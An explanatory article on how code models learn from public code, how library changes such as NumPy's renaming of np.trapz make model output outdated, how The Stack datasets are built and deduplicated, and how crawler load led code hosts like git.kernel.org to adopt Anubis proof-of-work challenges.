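# Training data for code models when crawlers are blocked and programming frameworks change

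## How code models learn from public code and why the supply might fail

A code model is a language model trained or used to read and write programs. Programmers mostly use such models through products like GitHub Copilot, which completes code in an editor, and Claude Code, which takes a whole task and edits the files itself. The models learn much of what they know about programming from material that programmers put on the open web for one another. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, lists GitHub, where people store and share code, and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, among the sources. That supply has come into doubt because more websites now block crawlers and because programming libraries keep changing after a model's training data ends. How much either problem matters depends on how a model learns from code.

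### Predicting the next token

Developers begin by gathering a training corpus and cutting it into tokens, units of text that usually cover a few characters of code. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of the corpus and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next. It then adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the model, so that the real token would have received a higher probability. Over the whole corpus, training tries to make this sum (the loss) as small as it can:

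loss = −Σ log p(next token | the tokens before it)

Each prediction of the next token adds to the training loss, from almost nothing when the model is confident and right to a large amount when it is confident and wrong. Nothing in this process identifies which function is current or which file is ten years old.

When a context recurs often in the training data, the loss is smallest if the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the corpus. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar et al., 2026) tested something close to this with ordinary English. It counted which verb forms followed phrases such as "In 1960 there" in the training data of OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is published. The models' probabilities closely matched the counts. When pretraining moved on to a smaller, curated mix of text, the year at which the models switched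 from "was" to "is" shifted from 2022 or earlier to 2023 or later. Pretraining treats library calls the same way, though they are very different from verb tense.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its corpus holds little or nothing, but its knowledge of a given source can be older than that. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, collected monthly versions of about 5,000 Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured which month's version each model predicted best. The RedPajama models predicted the 2019 versions best, even though their corpus included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues attributed such gaps to the large amount of old text in fresh web crawls and to deduplication, the removal of repeated files, which misses copies that differ slightly. Public code presumably has the same problem, since a crawl made today also collects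 abandoned projects that are still online.

A model's weights are fixed once training ends. When someone uses the model, its predictions depend on both the weights and the context, which includes the user's request, the open file and perhaps a page of documentation. A line of documentation can therefore change the output of a model whose weights hold only the old function, though it does not always do so. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 270 library changes that postdated most of their training data. Given only a short description of a change, the models took it up about 75% of the time, and only 43% of the programs that took it up ran. With full documentation, 66% of such programs ran. These were older models, such as CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but the conflict between weights and context also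 occurs in current models. The experiments in *NovelAPIBench* (2026) suggest that documentation supplies the changing details and further training makes a model better at applying them.

### How libraries change

A library is code that other programs reuse. Its API (application programming interface) is the set of functions, names and parameters that those programs use to call it. Maintainers add functions to an API and deprecate others, which means that the old call still works but prints a warning that it will go away. Later they remove the deprecated functions. They also change parameters. For example, NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays, once let users of `np.percentile` choose a calculation rule with a parameter named `interpolation`. Version 2.4.0 removed that parameter in favour of `method`, according to NumPy's release notes.

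Unlike all of these, a changed default may never produce an error or a warning. NumPy 2.0.0, for example, changed the default threshold below which `np.linalg.lstsq`, a function that fits equations to data, treats very small numbers as zero. Code that relied on the old default still runs but may return a different answer. In *NEP 23*, NumPy's policy on such changes, Gommers (2018) ranks an incorrect result as worse than an error or even a crash. Gommers was writing for maintainers, but the ranking also suits anyone who checks a model's code by running it.

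Version numbers are supposed to indicate such changes. Under SemVer's *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*, a widely used convention, the 2 in version 2.4.1 is the major number, the 4 is the minor number and the 1 is the patch number. Maintainers must raise the major number for any incompatible change, the minor number for new features or deprecations, and the patch number for bug fixes. While the major number is 0, anything may change at any time. These rules apply only to projects that adopt them, and NumPy has not. According to NumPy's *For downstream package authors*, its minor releases may remove deprecated code once users have had warnings for at least two releases.

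### From trapz to trapezoid

A renamed function in NumPy shows how these points are connected. The function `np.trapz` estimates the area under a curve by dividing it into trapezoids. Given the heights 1, 2 and 3, one unit apart, it returns 4. NumPy 2.0.0 introduced the name `np.trapezoid` for the same function, with the same parameters, and deprecated the old name. Version 2.4.0 removed the old name. The timeline below uses dates from NumPy's release list (NumPy, 2026).

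| NumPy version | Released | `np.trapz` | `np.trapezoid` |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1.26 | before June 2024 | works | does not exist |
| 2.0 to 2.3 | from 16 June 2024 | works, with a warning | works |
| 2.4 onward | from 20 December 2025 | fails | works |

A project that still runs on NumPy 1.26 needs the old name, while one on 2.4 needs the new name. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models make anachronistic errors, its term for calls that suit some version of a library but not the one in use.

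Suppose now that a corpus holds 1,000 calls to `np.trapz` and 50 to `np.trapezoid`. Both counts are invented. Suppose also that the code around the calls looks alike throughout, and treat each name as a single token. If the model gives the old name probability p and the new name 1 − p, its loss on these calls is

−1,000 log p − 50 log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p = 1,000/1,050, or about 95%. A model that always writes the likeliest token will write `np.trapz` every time. One that draws at random according to its probabilities will write `np.trapezoid` about once in 21 attempts. The training data includes the new name, and the model has learned it. The old name simply outnumbers it.

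In practice the surrounding code varies, which helps. Suppose 50 of the 1,050 calls are in files with some other sign of NumPy 2, and 40 of those 50 use the new name. The best probability for `np.trapezoid` is then 80% in those files. Only 10 of the other 1,000 calls use the new name, so there the best probability is 1%. The same weights can therefore produce either name, depending on the preceding code.

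In *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in seven models of the time. They took 28,125 functions from public Python code, each of which used either a deprecated call or its replacement, and cut them off just before that call. Among completions that used one of the two, the deprecated call appeared 70–90% of the time when the original function had used it, and 9–18% of the time when the original had used the replacement. The overall rate was 25–38%, but about a third of the functions were outdated to begin with, so a model that only imitated the surrounding code would score in the same range. The results for simple renamings are more useful for understanding `np.trapz`. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, had moved a group of functions without changing their parameters, and the deprecated forms made up roughly 50–70% of the relevant completions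 for that group. When old and new calls appear in nearly identical code, the context gives a model little basis for choosing between them.

The counts give only a rough estimate of the odds, which can shift when model developers remove duplicates, give some sources extra weight and train further on selected examples after pretraining. Time alone corrects the imbalance slowly, because the old calls stay online and users are slow to switch. Gommers noted that most NumPy users do not notice deprecation warnings and that some wait more than a year or two before upgrading.

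### What each kind of source teaches

Repositories, the folders in which projects keep their code, show function calls in working programs. Many also contain a file that lists the library versions the project needs, and their history records the code before and after each change. One commit (a recorded change) on GitHub, *numpy 2.0 copy-keyword and trapz vs trapezoid*, makes a program import either `trapz` or `trapezoid`, depending on the installed version of NumPy. A model can learn from such an example that the names are interchangeable and that the version determines which one to use, which it couldn't learn from a file that just calls `np.trapz`.

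Documentation gives a function's parameters, their meaning and sometimes the version that introduced it. It also goes out of date. NumPy's documentation for `np.trapz` has remained online after the function's removal, and nothing in the parameter list distinguishes it from its successor. Issues, the public reports of bugs and tasks on a project, connect a symptom with a cause. In *numpy.trapz is deprecated*, an issue on the code site of the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO, someone quoted NumPy's warning, named the two places that used the function and asked for the recommended replacement. Code reviews add the arguments over whether a change is right, which the finished code seldom preserves. Posts on question-and-answer sites usually start with someone who is stuck. The question describes the problem in a beginner's words, often with the error message, and the answers explain a fix and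 sometimes correct one another.

### Crawling and cloning

Most of this material reaches a corpus by one of two routes. One is a crawler, a program that fetches web pages in bulk. It starts from a list of addresses, requests each page, saves the text, collects the links and adds them to the list. A site can publish a file named robots.txt that states which pages crawlers may fetch. With the lines `User-agent: ExampleBot` and `Disallow: /`, a site asks the crawler named ExampleBot to stay away from all its pages. Compliance is voluntary, so a site that wants to enforce its rules has to refuse requests, for instance by blocking network addresses or setting a test that automated visitors fail.

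Git, the program that most software projects use to record changes, can clone a repository, or copy it to another machine, with one command. The server sends the files and their recorded history in a single transfer, and later updates carry only what is new. A crawler must request the same material from the website page by page. A project with 1,000 files and 5,000 commits can have up to five million pages that each show one file at one moment, not counting the pages that compare versions. Git also does not check robots.txt, so a site can turn crawlers away from its pages while anyone can still clone its code.

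Cloning a repository and crawling its web pages also collect different material. A clone contains the code, its history and the short messages that programmers attach to commits. It usually leaves out issues and reviews, which are stored in the hosting site's own database, so a block on crawlers can cut off the discussion of a project while leaving the code available. Neither method establishes permission to use the code. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, allows reuse with few conditions, but plenty of public code has other terms or no licence.

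### The scarcity argument

People worried about the supply of training text in general before they worried about code. In December 2024, Nicola Jones reported in Nature that the research institute Epoch AI estimated usable text on the internet was growing by less than 10% a year, while training sets were more than doubling. Epoch AI projected that a typical training set would be as large as the entire stock of public text around 2028. Jones also reported that an audit led by Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that sites were closing more of their text to crawlers. In the most used, highest-quality web sources, the share of tokens closed to crawlers rose from under 3% in 2023 to between 20% and 33% in 2024. Both findings concern text in general and don't measure the stock of public code.

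Applied to code, the argument runs like this:

1. A model's knowledge of a library comes mainly from public code and public writing about it, roughly in proportion to how often each usage appears.
2. Libraries keep changing, so models need a steady flow of new material to offset the old.
3. That flow is falling short, because training sets outgrow the stock, sites shut out crawlers and fewer programmers ask and answer questions in public.
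4. Nothing else, such as documentation in the context, retraining on a specific change or code that models generate and test themselves, will make up the difference.
5. Therefore code models will fall behind the libraries they are meant to use.

The argument depends heavily on premise 4. Someone can accept the earlier premises and still reject the conclusion by arguing that a coding agent (a model that works in a loop, running commands and tests) will detect that `np.trapz` fails and look up the replacement. Premise 3 treats four shortages as one, although they have different remedies.

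A shortage of total volume means too little code of any kind. It would hurt most where examples are few, as with an obscure function that appears three times in the whole corpus. It has little to do with the `np.trapz` problem, because ten times as much code in the same proportions would leave the old name at 95%, and adding 1,000 old calls to the original corpus would raise that to almost 98%. A shortage of access or permission means the code exists but a developer cannot fetch it or may not use it. A licence agreement or an open clone could help with this kind of shortage without any new code being written.

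Even a large, open corpus may contain much less code written after a framework change than before it, and a deal for an archive of old answers would not fix that. Explanations can be scarce even when recent code is plentiful. A corpus could contain thousands of recent calls to `np.trapezoid` but no text explaining that NumPy 2.0 introduced the name, or that a project on NumPy 1.26 still needs the old one.

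## The Stack and the supply of public code

Of the four shortages, a shortage of total volume is the easiest to check, because anyone can inspect The Stack, a very large collection of public code. It is a series of datasets for training code models. BigCode, a collaboration between Hugging Face (a company that hosts models and datasets) and the software company ServiceNow, made the first two versions. Hugging Face's code research team made the third.

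### Three versions

BigCode announced The Stack on 27 October 2022. It took 220.92 million repository names from GH Archive, a log of public activity on GitHub, and downloaded 137.36 million of the repositories, according to ServiceNow's *BigCode collaboration introduces The Stack*. Weights & Biases' *The Stack* reported that filtering cut the data from more than 92 terabytes to 3. That release covered 30 programming languages. Version 1.1 raised this to 358 and extended the list of permissive licences to 193, according to the changelog in BigCode's *The Stack*. It also dropped three licences (MPL, EPL and LGPL) that require people who distribute modified code to share their changes.

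BigCode took the code for version 2 of The Stack, in 2024, from Software Heritage, an archive of public source code from GitHub and other hosts. The dataset listed only file identifiers, so users had to fetch the files from the archive themselves. Hugging Face then returned to GitHub for version 3, using its own crawler. It released version 3 in 2026, but the crawl ended on 7 August 2025.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
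|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
| Source | GitHub | Software Heritage | GitHub |
| Newest code | 2022 | 2023 | August 2025 |
| Full corpus | 6.4 TB | 67.5 TB | 113.7 TB |
| Training set | about 200 billion tokens | about 550 billion tokens | about 4.9 trillion tokens |
| Languages | 358 | 618 | 713 (770 in the full corpus) |
| Licences | permissive | permissive, or none found | permissive, or none found |

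Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* describes the full corpus, which has 224 million repositories. The training set has 173 million, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The training set contains source code and Jupyter notebooks (documents that mix code with its results), but no issues, pull requests (proposed changes to a project and the discussion of them) or separately collected documentation. Version 3 therefore adds far more code than explanation. All of its data predates NumPy 2.4, which removed `np.trapz` in December 2025.

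The training set has grown ninefold since version 2, but this overstates how much new code people wrote, because the full corpus grew only 1.7 times. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that Hugging Face's team, while building version 3, found a bug that had made version 2 discard more files than intended. Removing near-duplicates cut version 2 from 67.5 to 32.1 terabytes, but version 3 only from 113.7 to 99.3. Much of the added training text was probably already on GitHub in 2023.

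### What the pipeline removes

The crawler for version 3 downloaded only the latest state of each repository's default branch. It skipped forks (copies of a repository under another account) with fewer than five stars, which are GitHub's bookmarks and a rough sign of popularity. Hugging Face lists 43.9 billion files in these repositories but has no contents for 28.3 billion of them. Some of those files were binary or larger than 5 megabytes, and others were text in a format that the language detector could not identify.

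A single snapshot also leaves out each project's history. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) measured the size of that history in a random sample of 306 active repositories. In the typical repository, all versions of all files came to 19 times the size of the current code. In 25 mature projects, the figure was 89 times. Most of this text is repetition, since only 8.7% of the bytes in a changed file were new in the typical repository. But the new text can be useful because it can show a change such as the switch from `np.trapz` to `np.trapezoid`, while the snapshot contains only the result.

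Next, the pipeline uses a program called ScanCode to look for licences in files with names like LICENSE, COPYING or README. It applies any licence found to every file in the same folder and its subfolders, then removes files under non-permissive licences. BigCode tested the effect of such a rule in *The Stack*, its paper on the first version of the dataset, by training models with 350 million parameters on Python code. Models trained only on permissively licensed code matched earlier models such as Codex at writing programs from descriptions, but models trained on code under all licences did much better. These models were very small, but the result clearly shows a shortage of permissively licensed code even though code itself was plentiful.

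Exact duplicates are easy to remove. The pipeline computes a hash, a short fingerprint, from each file's contents and keeps one file per hash. Of the 51.76 billion files that BigCode downloaded for version 1, only 5.28 billion were distinct.

#### How MinHash finds near-duplicates

Two files that differ by one character have different fingerprints, so finding near-duplicates requires a measure of overlap. For example, a two-line program might contain `import numpy as np` followed by `area = np.trapz(y)`, while a second version calls `np.trapezoid(y)` instead. Without punctuation, each program has eight words, which form seven pairs of neighbouring words. The programs share five pairs and have nine distinct pairs in total. Their Jaccard similarity, the number of shared pairs divided by the number of distinct pairs, is 5/9, or about 56%.

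Billions of files are too many to compare with one another this way, so all three versions use MinHash, which reduces each file to a short signature. Each hash function gives every word pair an arbitrary but repeatable number, and the signature records the smallest number each function produces for the file. The example below uses three invented hash functions.

| Word pair | Found in | Hash 1 | Hash 2 | Hash 3 |
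|---|---|---|---|---|
| import numpy | both | 41 | 17 | 63 |
| numpy as | both | 12 | 58 | 29 |
| as np | both | 77 | 35 | 80 |
| np area | both | 26 | 90 | 44 |
| area np | both | 63 | 49 | 71 |
| np trapz | old program | 35 | 8 | 52 |
| trapz y | old program | 88 | 66 | 65 |
| np trapezoid | new program | 54 | 72 | 37 |
| trapezoid y | new program | 19 | 23 | 91 |

The old program's signature is 12, 8, 29 and the new one's is 12, 17, 29. They agree in two of three places, which gives a rough estimate of their true similarity, 56%. The method works because the smallest of the nine numbers is equally likely to belong to any of the pairs. The two minimums agree exactly when that number belongs to a shared pair, which has a probability of 5/9.

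Version 3 estimates how similar files are using sequences of five words and 256 hash functions. An index picks out files whose signatures partly agree, and the program compares only those. Files with an estimated similarity of at least 70% go into one cluster, and the training set keeps one file from each cluster. With 256 hash functions, the estimate is typically off by about three percentage points near that threshold.

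In longer files, a renamed function hardly affects the similarity. A 200-word file contains 196 five-word sequences, and changing one word in the middle alters five of them. The old and new files share 191 of their 201 distinct sequences, a similarity of 95%. If two repositories contain the same script and one has moved to `np.trapezoid`, only one version stays in the training set.

#### Which copy survives

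The choice between repositories depends on the number of stars, then forks, then whether the licence is permissive, and finally which repository is oldest. It does not depend on the file's date, so a popular repository that still calls `np.trapz` will be chosen over an obscure one that has replaced that call.

Chopra tested how much such a rule can matter by running BigCode's released deduplication script on every version of every file in a repository, in an order unrelated to date. The script reduced the typical history from 19 copies of the current code to about two. But it kept the current version of only 52% of files in the random sample, and 40% in the ten mature projects where Chopra could run it. Keeping the newest file in each cluster raised both figures to 94% and added very little text.

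Version 3 contains one snapshot per repository, so its pipeline does not choose between versions of a file within a project. It does choose between copies in different projects, where Chopra expected the same problem but did not measure it. Chopra also did not train any models, so the effect on their output is unknown. The study cites Jahanshahi and Mockus, who found that 17% of the files in version 2 had a newer version in their own repository. About one in six of those newer versions was a bug fix.

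#### Quality filters and personal data

The filters drop files with less than 25% alphabetic characters, very long lines, large blocks of encoded data or a notice that a tool generated them. This removes a lot of junk, such as compressed web scripts, but also client libraries that companies generate from their API specifications, which can accurately list an API's current names. The pipeline also strips notebook outputs, including any deprecation warnings.

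Finally, a model called StarPII detects names, passwords, keys, and email and IP addresses, and the pipeline replaces them with placeholders. It misses some personal data, and the full corpus is not redacted this way. Together, the steps after near-duplicate removal reduce version 3 from 99.3 terabytes to 15.9. This is a much larger cut than deduplication makes, so the supply of code depends heavily on what a developer considers worth keeping.

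### Where provenance fails

Suppose a programmer copies a file from a project under the GPL, which requires programs built on the code to carry the same licence, into a repository with a top-level MIT licence. Even if the file begins with a GPL notice, the pipeline labels the copy permissive, because ScanCode examines only files with licence-like names. The pipeline excludes the original but can keep the copy and record the wrong project as its source. The full corpus lists repositories that contain an identical file, but the original project may not be among them, since the pipeline has dropped its GPL files.

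If a repository has an MIT licence at the top and a GPL licence in one folder, version 3 leaves out that folder and keeps the rest. *Stack V2*, a filtered copy of version 2 from the Common Pile project, is stricter and keeps a repository only if every licence detected in it is on a list of approved open licences. Version 3 also keeps files with no detected licence. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* points out that such files give the public no right to reuse them.

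Programmers can search for their repositories with the tool "Am I in The Stack?" and ask Hugging Face to remove them from later releases. BigCode first applied these requests in version 1.1, which covered those received by 15 November 2022. The procedure works by repository, so it leaves out people who contribute to someone else's project. In the forum thread *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a contributor to the NixOS operating system objected to the collection but had no authority to opt out for the organisation. Removal also does not affect copies in other people's repositories or models already trained.

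Courts have settled little of this. In *Doe v. GitHub*, filed in November 2022, anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot, partly because it could reproduce their code without the copyright notices. In 2024 the trial judge dismissed the claim about missing notices, ruling that the output had to be identical to the original, but let the programmers appeal that point before trial. Their claim for breach of open-source licences survived. The programmers did not sue for ordinary copyright infringement, so the case is unlikely to decide whether training on public code is lawful.

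Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin (AIAL, 2025) has published such a summary for SmolLM3, a small open model. It lists The Stack v2 as one of the sources. Because that dataset is public, a programmer can look up the individual files in it, which would not be possible if the summary named only a private crawl.

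### Supply and demand

Version 3's 4.9 trillion tokens are a small fraction of what the largest training runs use. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) mentions, in passing and without a breakdown, that frontier pretraining data amounts to hundreds of trillions of tokens. As an illustration, if a run used 100 trillion tokens and a fifth of them were code, the developer would need 20 trillion tokens of code, or about four passes through version 3. For comparison, Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the stock of usable public text was roughly 300 trillion tokens.

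Public code is still growing. The full corpus of version 3 has 63% more repositories than BigCode downloaded for version 1. This difference is a poor measure of the growth rate because Hugging Face added repository names from Software Heritage and left out most forks. *UltraData-Code* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate archive that covered about 192 million public GitHub repositories as of July 2025. Screening and cleaning left 7.11 billion file records, and further removals, mostly of near-duplicates, reduced these to 3.98 billion.

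Tu and colleagues assert that public code of sufficient quality is becoming harder to obtain. Their experiments support the narrower claim that careful selection can partly make up for having less code. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on another 10 billion tokens, drawn either from their broad pool or from files chosen for clear algorithmic content. The chosen files raised its success rate by 7.8 percentage points on EvalPlus, a set of short Python problems, and by 5.1 on MultiPL-E, which covers several languages. Short, self-contained problems are a weak test of whether a model knows the current version of a library.

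#### What repetition costs

A developer who runs out of new code can train on the old code again. Studies that Chopra reviews found diminishing returns after roughly four passes through a dataset. Repeating some of the data much more than the rest can also make a model worse. In one experiment, repeating 0.1% of a corpus 100 times made a model with 800 million parameters perform like one with 400 million.

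Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, studied what happens when computing power is plentiful but data is not. A standard formula, the Chinchilla scaling law, predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The other letters are constants fitted to experiments. The formula adds the effect of model size to the effect of data, so cutting the data from 400 million to 100 million tokens should raise the loss by the same amount at every model size. In the experiments, the loss rose more for larger models. A larger model has more capacity to memorise a small dataset, and memorised details do not help it predict new text. On this evidence, a shortage of data would raise the loss most for the largest models.

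Better training methods partly make up for having less data. Much stronger weight decay, which pulls the model's weights towards zero and so discourages memorisation, reduced the loss of a 257-million-parameter model from 3.88 to 3.42 when researchers tuned it together with the other training settings. They then added a second task, in which the model predicts the next token with some of the preceding tokens hidden at random. On web text, they estimated that this was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique data. It also reduced the loss on code from The Stack v2 at all five model sizes, by 0.008 to 0.020. All of these models were tiny by current standards, with at most 1.4 billion parameters and a few hundred million unique tokens. The results are evidence that these methods help, but weak evidence of how much they would help in a run that repeats trillions of tokens.

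### Code written by models

A growing part of the new supply comes from the models themselves. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* notes that a 2025 crawl of GitHub includes substantial amounts of code that AI wrote or helped to write, but does not give the share. The share is hard to work out from Version 3 because its label for generated files depends on a conventional file-type detector, and it leaves out the commit messages that credit some coding assistants.

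Some evidence suggests that AI-written code can be good training material. Tu and colleagues had a language model turn their selected files into programming exercises with explanations, solutions and tests. Replacing half of the selected files in the training data with these exercises raised the trained model's success rate by another 8.4 points on EvalPlus and 8.1 on MultiPL-E. But the researchers designed the exercises for teaching and based them on code they had already selected, which isn't true of ordinary AI-written commits.

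The main worry when libraries change is that AI-written code will feed outdated calls back into training data. A model that tends to write `np.trapz` puts it into new repositories, and the next crawl collects those calls as recent code. Testing reduces the problem where the old call fails, as on NumPy 2.4, but helps less with deprecated functions that still work and with changed defaults. The effect of AI-written code on the next generation of models probably depends on how thoroughly it was checked, by people or programs, before publication.

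### Whether a shortage shows in the results

If developers were running short of code, one would expect their models to stop improving at predicting it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) gives OpenAI's record of this ability for 13 models since GPT-3.5. After pretraining each model, OpenAI tested it on the same sample of the company's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

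The measure is log-perplexity, the average loss per token. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a much later model, according to a summary by the news aggregator overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the geometric mean probability that the models gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40%, then 47%. Cotra and colleagues calculated that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. Raschka (2026) took the record as support for the view in the title of *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

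The record counts against the idea that a lack of code has already stopped progress in pretraining, but it does not show why the loss fell. OpenAI may have found more data or chosen it better. Patel and Han's experiments make that plausible. They combined public training methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 and found that better data had improved efficiency 12-fold and better models 3.7-fold. They too worked at a small scale, and measured benchmark scores instead of loss.

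Better algorithms could also explain the fall. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the AI company Magic reported matching an open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, with about a fiftieth of the computation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gw argued that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied its accumulated research and extra computing power all at once. That would explain both the slow years and the sudden drop without any change in the supply of code.

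Part of the pattern may come from the measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that the sample is small and that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift a per-token average. It adds that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, and attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period to later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models practise tasks such as writing code. A model could therefore make up for weak pretraining in ways these figures would not show.

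Average loss is nearly useless for measuring how well a model keeps up with changing libraries, because it could keep falling for years while the model still calls functions that no longer exist. If a model gives the correct new function name a probability of 5%, its loss on that token is about 3. If such a token occurs once in 10,000, the mistake adds about 0.0003 to the average, while the recent trend lowers the average by 0.156 a year. OpenAI's sample is also fixed, so it cannot include API changes made after OpenAI collected it.

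## Code hosts that turn crawlers away, from git.kernel.org to Codeberg

Public code only helps model developers who can download it. Several code hosts, the sites that store repositories and display them on the web, have put obstacles in front of crawlers because automated traffic was overloading their servers. The most detailed measurements come from git.kernel.org, the main code host for the Linux kernel. Ryabitsev (2026), who helps run the site for the Linux Foundation, published them in *Creepy crawlies* on 29 August.

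### Measurements from git.kernel.org

The site receives about 6 million requests a day for commits. Before answering, the server requires the visitor's browser to do a small computation. About 66% of the requests get no further and 33% pass. Ryabitsev considers only about 2% of the site's traffic legitimate. Producing commit pages for crawlers occupies 14 to 16 of the site's 90 processor cores, more than cloning and all other legitimate use combined. He puts the average at 20% of capacity, although 14 to 16 of 90 cores is closer to 17%.

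The numbers of requests received and challenges passed are counts from server logs, but the senders have to be inferred. In a discussion of the data, Ryabitsev explained that he identifies crawlers afterwards, from an address's pattern of requests and from the age and origin of the commits. A request for an old commit in an abandoned fork, for example, probably did not come from a developer at work. The 2% rests on what he calls "a bunch of generous assumptions", and the number of cores also depends on which pages he attributes to crawlers. Shortly before, he had put the load at a third of capacity and called his figure of 7 million crawler requests a day a "guesstimate". The 2% he classes as legitimate also includes automated link checkers and tools that verify security fixes.

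The crawlers may be collecting training data for AI, as Ryabitsev believes, but this is not certain. Someone who replied to his earlier post called that explanation "a best guess". *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), a paper on detecting automated visitors, cites a study in which the crawlers of major AI companies generally obeyed robots.txt, while several AI applications did not. The crawlers at git.kernel.org ignore robots.txt and pose as ordinary browsers, which fits small or unscrupulous collectors at least as well as the large laboratories. They spread their requests over so many household and mobile connections that each address sends only four or five. By the time Ryabitsev can recognise an address as a crawler's, it has stopped sending requests.

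### A billion pages for one history

The Linux repository holds about 1.48 million commits, and git.kernel.org hosts about 922 forks of it. A crawler that follows every link can therefore request about 1.36 billion commit pages (1.48 million × 922). Nearly all are duplicates, because the forks share most of their history. The server stores this shared history efficiently, but its web interface builds each page on request. The interface can also compare any two commits, which adds about 1.1 trillion possible pages for a single fork.

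A single clone delivers a repository's whole history. It's FOSS's *AI Crawlers Are Bleeding The Linux Kernel Repo's Compute Power* reports Ryabitsev's estimate that cloning Linux takes about 200 seconds of one core's time, while rendering all 1.48 million commits as web pages takes 280 hours, about 5,000 times as much. Ryabitsev estimates that doing so for every fork takes 258,160 hours.

These estimates fit the measured load. At 280 hours for 1.48 million pages, each page takes 0.68 seconds. If a third of the 6 million daily requests get through, the servers render 2 million pages a day, which takes about 16 cores (2,000,000 × 0.68 / 86,400). At that rate, the crawlers would need nearly two years to fetch every commit page once.

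Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, has a similar problem. Bots account for 35% of its page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic, according to *L'enclosure des communs numériques sous la pression de l'IA* (Fines Schlumberger, 2026). People mostly read popular articles, which nearby servers have cached. Crawlers also fetch obscure articles, which have to come from the central servers.

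Ryabitsev has no good explanation for why anyone would collect code this way. A commenter in *Creepy Crawlies*, a Hacker News thread about his post, suggested that someone who crawls the entire web has little reason to write a special procedure for the small part that can be cloned. That is plausible, and it would mean that much of the load comes from collectors with no particular interest in code. Cloning can overload a server too. Ryabitsev says that when the site does go down, the usual cause is an automated build system that makes many partial clones at once.

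### How Anubis works

git.kernel.org uses Anubis, a program that the developer Xe Iaso wrote after crawlers overwhelmed Iaso's own Git server. Anubis requires proof of work, which means that a visitor's computer must complete a computation before the server sends a page. The steps below come from Iaso's *Block AI scrapers with Anubis* and Iaso's later design note, *docs/design*.

1. The server derives a string of text, the challenge, from details of the request, such as the visitor's network address and browser, and from the current week.
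2. The visitor's browser adds a number to the end of the challenge and computes a hash of the result. The hash is 64 digits long, and each digit has 16 possible values.
3. If the hash does not begin with enough zeros, the browser tries the next number.
4. The browser sends the first number that works. The server checks it by computing a single hash, then issues a cookie that admits the visitor for a week.

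The only practical way to find a suitable number is to keep trying. Each digit of the hash has a 1 in 16 chance of being zero, so finding a hash with k leading zeros takes 16^k attempts on average. Anubis calls k the difficulty. The times in this table assume 200,000 hashes a second, an invented but reasonable speed for a phone.

| Difficulty | Average attempts | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 0.3 seconds |
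| 5 | 1,048,576 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 16,777,216 | 84 seconds |

By chance, about one visitor in 20 needs more than three times the average number of attempts, which at difficulty 6 would mean a wait of over four minutes.

When Ryabitsev announced the challenge for git.kernel.org, he said he hated it but that the alternatives, such as dependence on a particular vendor, were worse. He set the difficulty to 4, and the crawlers stopped immediately. A few months later they came back and solved it. Raising the difficulty to 5 kept them out for a few more months, but phone users had to wait several seconds while their phones became uncomfortably warm. Crawlers now solve that level too. Ryabitsev wrote that at difficulty 6 only "extremely patient people" could use the site. One user replied that the challenge had once kept a laptop busy for more than three minutes.

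#### Why the effect faded

Anubis probably succeeded at first mainly because most crawlers could not run JavaScript, which its puzzle requires. They would have failed at any difficulty. Iaso wrote from the start that Anubis would admit a crawler whose operator took the trouble to solve the challenge. Once operators had done that work, their crawlers only had to do the computation, which is easy on good hardware.

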